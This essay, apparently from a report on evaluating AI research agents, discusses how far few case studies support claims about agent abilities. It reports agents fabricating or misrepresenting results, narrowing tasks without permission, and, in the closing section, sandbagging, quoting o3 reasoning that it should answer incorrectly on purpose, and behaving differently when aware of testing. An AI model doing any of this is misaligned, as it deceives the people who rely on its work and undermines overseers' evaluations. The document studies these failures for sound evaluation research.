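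Six days may also have been too few, since the original authors had worked for months. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents left money unspent and that the reviewers criticised the quality of the experiments, not their number. The first point holds for the two main runs but not for the repeat, in which the agent ran out of money before it could properly test its preferred solution.

The study also left out Anthropic's strongest model at the time, Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research. Kirgis and colleagues said they were seeking access and planned to test Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on more papers. Until somebody runs those tests, the two rejections are only indirect evidence about models stronger than the ones in the study.

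Finally, several of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves at a runaway pace. They disclose this and say they guarded against bias by recruiting coauthors with other views, giving the agents generous budgets and adding instructions to correct problems from the pilots. They also want future teams to include "adversarial collaborators", people who expect the opposite result. The paper's coauthors already disagree over whether the agents lacked creativity or had become fixed on an early conclusion. The researchers' prior views matter most when they draw conclusions about the pace of progress. The companion essay argues that improvement on easily checked tasks alone won't lead to explosive progress, but two rejected papers do not test that claim.

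### Newer models

The closest later test, *Into the Unknown*, came out in October 2026 and covers more questions and newer models. Ten scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to existing papers in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics, and listed the conditions a successful one would have to meet. Nine agents attempted all 15, with no time limit. The agents included Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol from the shadow evaluations, and also Fable 5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

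None of the 135 papers met all the conditions. If the 15 directions were a random sample and the grading was sound, zero successes in 15 attempts would put the upper limit on an agent's success rate at 22%, compared with 84% after two rejections. The logs also showed familiar weaknesses. The agents checked their own work too leniently, backtracked too little and reduced the scope of their projects without permission.

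The findings on honesty were very different. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which subagents made up or misrepresented results, but the main agent caught all of them before the final draft. In *Into the Unknown*, 114 of the 135 papers failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. All 15 papers by Opus 4.8 and all 15 by Fable 5 failed. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 11 of its 15 papers passing.

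Part of the difference may come from the instructions, since the main agent in the shadow evaluations had specific orders to double-check its subagents. The standards also differed. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a separate analysis of the same 135 papers, explains that a paper passed a stage of the grading only if it met every criterion that counted, based on four combined assessments by an AI judge. Such a rule can reject good work. For example, a judge with an independent 2% chance of wrongly failing each of 50 criteria would reject 64% of perfect papers. The judge was GPT-6 Astra, which may have favoured its own papers.

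Agents based on several newer models also fell short of experts' standards on open-ended research, though the questions were different and an AI graded the work. The late 2026 results from METR and Epoch AI described earlier fit this pattern.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) is more favourable, judging the agent-written research drafts that its authors checked to be "not obviously worse than an average paper in the same fields". This is compatible with the rejections, because an average paper would probably not get into NeurIPS or satisfy a scientist's own list of conditions. The paper also reports that the agents wrote faster than its authors could review, so the verdict covers only part of the output. Nobody has yet given such drafts to reviewers as well informed as Africa and Nguyen, who needed days to find what was wrong with two.

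## How a few cases can support a wider claim

Announcements of an AI success rarely mention how many attempts it took. A system that succeeds 10% of the time has an 88% chance of at least one success in twenty attempts (1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88), and even a system that succeeds 1% of the time has an 18% chance. The five accepted reports raise the same doubt about how many tasks were tried. An agent that writes an acceptable report on 10% of tasks would succeed on five random tasks out of five only once in 100,000 studies. If it can try 50 tasks, it has a 57% chance of producing at least five acceptable reports, and a reader who sees only those five can't tell whether the agent tried five tasks or 50.

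### Papers sent to peer review

The AI Scientist-v2, built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI with university researchers, generates research ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. In 2025 its developers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might be AI-written, but not which ones. They gave one paper scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, high enough for acceptance, and scored the other two too low. The developers withdrew the higher-scoring paper, as agreed with the organisers beforehand.

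The three submitted papers were chosen from 37 write-ups. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) explain in *The AI Scientist-v2* that people chose three of the system's ideas, ran the whole system several times on each, and submitted the best paper from each. Of the 37 write-ups, 24 were for the idea behind the successful paper.

This selection does not weaken the claim that the system *can* write a paper that passes workshop review, because nobody edited the papers. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* that without the filtering, the system would still have written the same papers, along with others, at a greater total cost. Yamada and colleagues also say they wanted to know whether at least one paper could pass review, "and not what fraction of the time it can do so".

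Selection matters a great deal for a claim about rates. One in three is the acceptance rate for the papers that people had picked as the best. If reviewers would have rejected the other 34, the rate across all write-ups would be one in 37, but the true rate is unknown because those 34 were never sent to reviewers.

It also matters whether the selection happens before or after review. If a developer picks the best paper before submission, reviewers still judge it as they would any other. A developer who sends papers to many venues and reports only the acceptances also benefits from lenient reviewers, which makes each acceptance less reliable. Lu and colleagues say they tried only one venue, which rules out selection after review for their three papers.

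A second system, Zochi, passed a harder test. Intology's *zochi publishes a paper* announced that one of Zochi's papers had got into the main proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language processing. ACL (2025) reports more than 8,300 submissions and 1,700 acceptances to the main conference, or about 20%, compared with 70% at the workshop. Intology says it submitted only this paper because it considered the work valuable enough, but does not say how many papers Zochi had written. People made the figures, checked the results and code, and wrote the replies to reviewers. The acceptance shows that Zochi can produce a conference paper with this much help, but not how often it does so.

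*The Agentic Scientist* (2026) makes a more modest claim about a similar success. The system's developers submitted one paper to the ALIFE 2026 conference, which accepted it. They describe the system as a tool that human researchers used. Because they checked and edited the paper themselves, they do not present its acceptance as a measure of what the system does alone.

A report that gives the number of attempts also has to say what counts as an attempt. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) cites a project that generated about 5,000 ideas, of which 21 led to genuine innovations. The success rate was about 0.4% per idea, but the rate per finished paper could be far higher if the project discarded most ideas early. A low rate per idea may not matter if a program can reject bad ideas with little compute, but if an expert has to read every draft, the user needs to know the rate per draft.

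Outside evaluators can sometimes reveal how many failures a few selected papers leave out. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) reports that when Beel and colleagues evaluated the first version of The AI Scientist, five of 12 experiments failed to run properly, and four of the seven resulting papers contained incorrect or invented numbers. These figures don't give a success rate for the system's successor.

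### Making the choices in advance

Evaluators can prevent much of this selection by committing to their choices before they see any results. Suppose an evaluator publishes a list of 200 research questions, waits until the developer has fixed the model and scaffold, and then picks five by public lottery. Neither side can now favour questions that suit the agent. If a perfect grader accepted all five outputs, that would support a success rate of at least 48% on the 200 questions, at the usual confidence level. People could still disagree about whether the list represents research in general, but they could read it and point out what is missing.

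Developers can train on a published list of questions. To avoid this, the evaluator can publish only a digital fingerprint of the list, a short code that would expose any later change without revealing the questions. After the test, anyone can check the questions against the fingerprint.

Unseen tasks matter because a system may do well on a task by having seen many like it. Lampa (2026), in *We need more science in the judgment of AI*, gives the example of people who are impressed when a model writes a whole game from one request, although the internet is full of code for such games. Kirgis and colleagues avoided published answers by using questions from unpublished papers. But they did not choose those questions at random, and the method can only cover research whose authors are willing to take part.

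Evaluators should also state in advance what will count as success, which scientists call *preregistration*. Otherwise, Lampa argues, people adjust their expectations to fit whatever comes out. Suppose a worthless output has a 5% chance of meeting each of ten independent criteria. An evaluator who can choose among the criteria afterwards has a 40% chance of finding at least one that the output meets. For the five reports, a preregistered plan would specify the graders, the pass mark, the budget, when people may help the agent, and when a technical fault makes a run invalid.

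A strict plan can miss unexpected discoveries, such as the shadow evaluation's side result about the style of harmful answers. Lampa accepts that unplanned exploration is a good source of hypotheses, but wants researchers to test them separately afterwards. An evaluator could therefore report a surprising success as an existence claim, then preregister new tasks to measure how often it happens.

Finally, the evaluator should disclose every run, including pilots, crashes and runs the team declared invalid. Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting, where possible, the success rate per dollar or *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. With independent attempts, this is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the success rate per attempt, so the 88% at the start of this section is a pass@20. A system with a high pass@20 can be very useful for a task like writing a formal proof, where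 a program can find a successful attempt. It is less useful for research reports if an expert has to read all twenty.

### Generalising to a theory

Few case studies meet these conditions. Social scientists have long argued that a case can support a wider claim without being part of a random sample. In *Case Study Research*, first published in 1984, Robert Yin distinguishes *statistical generalisation*, from a sample to a population, from *analytic generalisation*, from a case to a theory. A physicist doesn't need a random sample of falling objects to test a theory of gravity. Yin argues that a researcher can similarly choose a case because a theory makes a clear prediction about it. A second case can then support the theory if the theory correctly predicts whether the two cases will give the same result or different ones.

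Kirgis and colleagues note that similar agents published an iPhone app almost unaided in the app study but failed to answer open-ended research questions in the shadow evaluations. One theory that fits both results is that agents can carry out work with a clear end point but are poor at judging when an open-ended problem is solved. The theory also predicts, for instance, that agents should do better at reproducing published research than at producing new research. This fits the rapid improvement at reproduction that Kirgis and colleagues report elsewhere.

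The main difficulty is that two cases usually fit several theories. The agent wrote and submitted the app in about 45 minutes, whereas the research runs lasted days, so perhaps agents do worse on longer tasks. To decide between the theories, an evaluator needs a case for which they predict different results. Anthropic's compiler project is a partial example. It lasted two weeks but had thorough tests to guide the agents, who made much more progress than agents did on the research questions. This is evidence that length alone doesn't explain the failures, although the compiler project also had a much larger budget and a team of agents.

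Even a correct theory of this kind would not give a success rate. A company could use it to identify which projects are risky to hand to an agent, but would still need to count successes on those projects to learn how risky they are.

### Hard cases and easy cases

The political scientist Harry Eckstein gave another reason to choose cases deliberately. In a 1975 essay on case studies, he argued that some cases are *crucial* because a theory is especially unlikely, or especially likely, to hold in them. His example was Robert Michels's early twentieth-century study of political parties, in which Michels found that small elites controlled even socialist parties committed to democracy. Eckstein reasoned that if elites take over there, they probably take over in organisations that care less about democracy.

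AI systems have written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to settle for more than four decades. Success seemed least likely on a problem this hard, so it seems reasonable to expect AI systems to prove many easier conjectures.

This reasoning assumes that what is easier for people is also easier for AI. Michels could rank organisations by their commitment to democracy, but nobody has a reliable ranking of mathematical problems by their difficulty for AI. Ranking them by their difficulty for people can be misleading, as METR found when Claude Opus 4.6 failed a few very easy tasks. Success on a hard problem is therefore better evidence about similar problems than about every problem that people find easier.

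In the shadow evaluations, the agents failed where success seemed most likely. Both submitted papers over the page limit, although the limit was explicit and they could easily count the pages. If agents obeyed such limits in 95% of long projects, the chance of violations in two independent projects would be only 1 in 400. This is strong evidence against the claim that these agents reliably follow simple instructions over several days.

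However, the evidence is weaker than the one-in-400 figure implies, because the two violations may share a cause, and the second could then add little to the first. Both runs used the same model and scaffold. The researchers also asked both agents for more readable versions near the end, which may have lengthened the papers.

### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues, in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996) and later work, that data support a claim only if the claim has passed a *severe test*. The data must agree with the claim, and the test must have been very likely to give a less favourable result if the claim were false. Whether the test could have exposed a false claim matters more than how the evaluator chose the case.

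By this standard, the workshop acceptance is weak evidence that The AI Scientist-v2 writes sound research. Suppose an unsound paper had a 40% chance of acceptance at this workshop, which accepted 70% of submissions. Even if the system wrote only unsound papers, at least one of its three submissions would then be accepted 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³ = 0.78).

Yamada and colleagues inspected the code behind the successful paper and found an overlap of about 57% between the training and test data, which could seriously affect its results. The reviewers mainly criticised the paper's justification, its use of only one type of network and its narrow range of experiments. An audit of the code would have tested the paper's soundness more severely than another round of ordinary reviews.

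To apply Mayo's second requirement, evaluators need to estimate how often a test passes a false claim. The 40% in this example is an assumption, and evaluators of open-ended work usually have nothing better. Here too, they could get an estimate by giving graders papers with planted errors, which is often easier than collecting a representative sample of research questions.

Bayesian critics such as the philosopher Colin Howson object that a claim can pass a severe test and still probably be false. Suppose one system in 1,000 can do original research, and a test passes every system that can and 5% of those that can't. A system that passes then has only about a 2% chance of being able to do original research. Mayo replies that the 2% describes a system drawn at random from those that pass, and does not measure how well the test probed the claim about this particular system. But someone deciding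 whether to rely on the system still needs a probability, which depends on how common the ability is as well as on the test.

### Looking for causes in the logs

An explanation of why a run succeeded or failed can help predict other runs. For example, if the log shows that an agent failed because a website blocked automated visitors, the agent will probably fail on other sites that do the same, but the failure is weak evidence about its ability to write software. If an agent succeeded by copying a solution from a project's history, it may fail on a new problem with no such history.

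Finished papers often leave out this information. In *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, Luo and colleagues tested how well audits could detect hidden faults in the methods of AI-written research. Audits based on the paper alone were right 53.7% of the time, hardly better than guessing on the balanced test set. Accuracy rose to 81.5% with records of the work, such as code and logs. Some of the faults were added deliberately, so accuracy might differ for faults that arise naturally.

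*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, published in May 2026, makes the broader case using the airline tasks in τ-bench, where another model plays the customer. The researchers examined the logs and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had reference answers that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight gave the simulated customer unclear instructions, and eight had errors in the database or grading. When the researchers removed these tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent completed in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

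The size of that increase partly reflects how they looked for errors. They began with tasks that nearly every agent failed and tasks on which more capable agents did unusually badly. Removing such tasks would tend to raise scores even if the tasks were sound. They checked each suspected error by hand, which makes the individual errors credible, but their search was less likely to find faulty tasks that agents wrongly pass.

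Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores, but in the logs GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in when a customer pushed for something the policy forbade. Real customers may push more often than simulated ones, so an airline would have good reason to expect the two models to perform differently in use.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* argues that the route to a success matters because a test should predict what will happen elsewhere, and the route affects whether the success would survive a change of conditions. This answers the objection that only outcomes matter, so a success by an unexpected route is still a success. The paper also argues that looking for one specific behaviour is much easier than carrying out the task. This answers the objection that an AI model must usually read such long logs, which brings back all the problems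 of AI graders. The second answer is convincing for a question like "did the agent open the answer file?" but less so for "why did the agent write a poor paper?"

People reading the logs can also miss important events, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. If a run contains three incidents and readers have a 50% chance of noticing each, they will miss all three about one time in eight. An evaluator can estimate how much readers miss by inserting known incidents into the logs and counting how many the readers find. Without such a check, finding no misconduct in a log of millions of words is weak evidence that there was none.

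### One set of failures, several explanations

People can also read the same log and disagree about why a system failed. Kirgis and colleagues described one failure in their shadow evaluations as a lack of creative problem-solving. Some coauthors instead saw it as faulty reasoning or "epistemic lock-in", which means holding on to an early conclusion despite later evidence. Other possible explanations were short-sightedness and functional fixedness, the tendency to see only an object's usual use. Some collaborators thought that settling early on a negative result resembled reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what the evaluator wanted.

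Which explanation is right affects what to expect on other tasks. If an agent lacks ideas, giving it a better one should help, whereas if it is stuck on an early conclusion, it should help to hand the task to a fresh copy that has not seen the earlier work. In the logs, the agents could have used subagents to restart in this way but rarely did, so we cannot tell from this whether restarting would have worked.

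Experiments can test such explanations better than further reading. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* advises researchers to avoid causal claims unless they have changed something and observed the effect, or done something close to that. The shadow evaluations include one informal experiment. Agents in the pilots settled on an approach too quickly, so the researchers added a 48-hour exploration period before the agents could start writing, although a subagent could end it early. Agents in the main runs still settled too quickly, so the lack of an instruction to explore is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

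The researchers also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold using the pilot results. It made broad changes based on a single observation, and none seemed to fix the underlying problems. Agents that study logs, like people, therefore risk over-generalising from one case.

The researchers admit that they may have noticed failures more readily when those failures fitted their expectations. Publishing the logs helps, because sceptics can look for evidence the researchers overlooked. It would help more if people with different explanations wrote down their predictions before the next run.

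### Right answers for the wrong reasons

An agent's own explanation can also be plausible but wrong. Eulig (2026), in *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, asked AI agents to solve a physics problem with a known answer. The agents used a simulation of particles passing a light detector buried in ice to determine whether the arrival times of photons, the particles of light, could distinguish electrons from muons, which are similar but heavier.

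One good method is to measure the share of photons that arrive within about a billionth of a second of the first one. This share is higher for muons, because a short part of a muon's path sends a sharp burst of light towards the detector. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted the problem five times under each of four sets of instructions. None of the five attempts with open-ended instructions found a reliable method based on timing, but all five attempts with instructions that included the formula used it correctly.

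In three of the open-ended attempts, the agent measured something that looked similar, the share of photons arriving in the first 20% to 25% of each event's total duration. At 10 metres, this share averaged 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, so it seemed to separate them well. The agent concluded that electrons produce the sharper initial burst, when in fact muons do. The share was higher for electrons because they produced far more photons at that distance. A few late photons stretched the event's duration, so most of the others fell within its first quarter. At 25 metres, where the numbers of photons were similar, both averages were 0.51 and the share no longer separated the two.

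Repeating the experiment a thousand times at 10 metres would have confirmed the result without exposing the mistake. Eulig therefore proposes that the evaluator work out what the agent's explanation predicts in a setting the agent did not use to support it, and then test that prediction. A failed prediction shows that the explanation is wrong or too broad, but a successful one doesn't prove it right, because a wrong explanation can also make correct predictions.

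Across all 28 attempts, including eight by two Gemini models, Eulig counted seven in which an apparently correct result came with a wrong explanation. The proposed check caught four of them. A second check, which required already knowing a good method, caught the other three. Eulig designed both checks after classifying the attempts, so they might catch a smaller share of new errors.

Eulig says that five attempts per set of instructions can show that this failure exists, but not how common it is. Three failures in five would fit a failure rate anywhere from 15% to 95%. The rate could also be quite different in chemistry or economics.

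Five attempts per condition can support a comparison when the difference is large enough. Agents chose the known method in none of the five open-ended attempts and in all five attempts with the formula. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 2/252, or 0.008, which is good evidence that having the formula changed the agents' performance on this problem. The result does not show that agents could never discover the method by themselves, because none in five is compatible with a success rate of up to 52%.

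### Repeating a study under different conditions

A replication is most informative when it changes something that might explain the original result. If a second run uses the same model, scaffold, question and grader as the first, it mainly tests whether the first result was due to chance. Changing one of these also tests whether the result depended on it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises readers to treat a single study as evidence about one configuration, not about AI in general.

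Kirgis and colleagues changed both the model and the scaffold when they repeated one of their research questions. The second failure made it less likely that the original model or the original scaffold was the sole cause. If the second attempt had succeeded, though, they could not have told which change was responsible. Changing several things at once is therefore an efficient way to test whether a result is robust, but it makes any difference hard to explain. The same research team also ran both attempts, so the replication can't show whether evaluators with different expectations would have got the same result.

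Remedies also need testing under different conditions. In Eulig's study, a five-step plan for agents to challenge their own conclusions seemed to help Claude. Claude combined a right-looking result with a wrong explanation in three of five attempts without the plan, and in none of five with it. The Gemini models made this error in both of their attempts with the plan. Two attempts are too few to estimate an error rate, and the Gemini models also ran in different software. But these two failures are enough to refute the claim that the plan always prevents the error.

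Experience in other fields suggests that evaluators should not assume their results will replicate. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* reports that only about half of published claims in the social and behavioural sciences show the same pattern when researchers test them with new data. AI studies may do better or worse, but they are also harder to replicate because developers keep changing the models. If a study records the exact model version, settings and instructions, others who get a different result can at least see what has changed.

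### Systems that know they are being tested

An AI system may behave differently if it detects that somebody is evaluating it. It might check its work more carefully or avoid an action it would take in ordinary use. It might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* quotes a log in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that scoring too well on physics questions would bring a penalty, and concluded that "we should intentionally answer incorrectly".

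If a system knows it is being tested, that is usually only a small problem for the claim that it can do something. An agent that writes a correct proof during a test has the ability to write that proof, though knowing about the test may have made it try harder. The main exception is a success that depends on exploiting the grader, such as a report that uses phrases the grader is known to like.

Awareness of being tested is a greater problem for the claim that a system *cannot* do something, because the system may fail deliberately. It is also a serious problem for claims about typical behaviour. Suppose an agent never falsifies data when it thinks it is being tested, but does so in 5% of ordinary projects. Ten thousand tests could find no falsification, which would put the confidence interval for the rate close to zero, and more tests of the same kind would only make the evaluator more confident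 in that wrong estimate.

The app study is better evidence of what the agent can do than of what it typically does. When the agent invented a phone number, it knew that the researchers were counting unnecessary requests for help. Apple's approval still shows that the agent could publish an app, but the invented number is much weaker evidence of how often the agent would make things up for a user who didn't mind questions.

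Kirgis and colleagues told their agents that they would be judged by NeurIPS standards. They argue that hiding a test from capable models is becoming impractical, and that explaining the standards gave the agents a better chance to show what they could do. This makes sense for a study of ability, because the rejections would be weaker evidence about the agents' ability if the agents had misunderstood the goal. But in a study of honesty or caution, telling the agent what the evaluator is looking for could change the behaviour being studied.

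Logs can show that an agent suspects a test if it writes this down, but an agent may recognise a test without mentioning it. An evaluator can learn more by giving some runs clear signs of a test and others as few as possible, then comparing the agent's behaviour. A difference would show that the signs affect its behaviour. If there is no difference, the agent may behave the same way in tests and in ordinary use, or it may have recognised the test in both groups. Comparing test logs with records of real work, where users permit it, avoids some of this uncertainty. However, real users bring different tasks, so the evaluator would need to match the tasks before attributing a difference to awareness of being tested.
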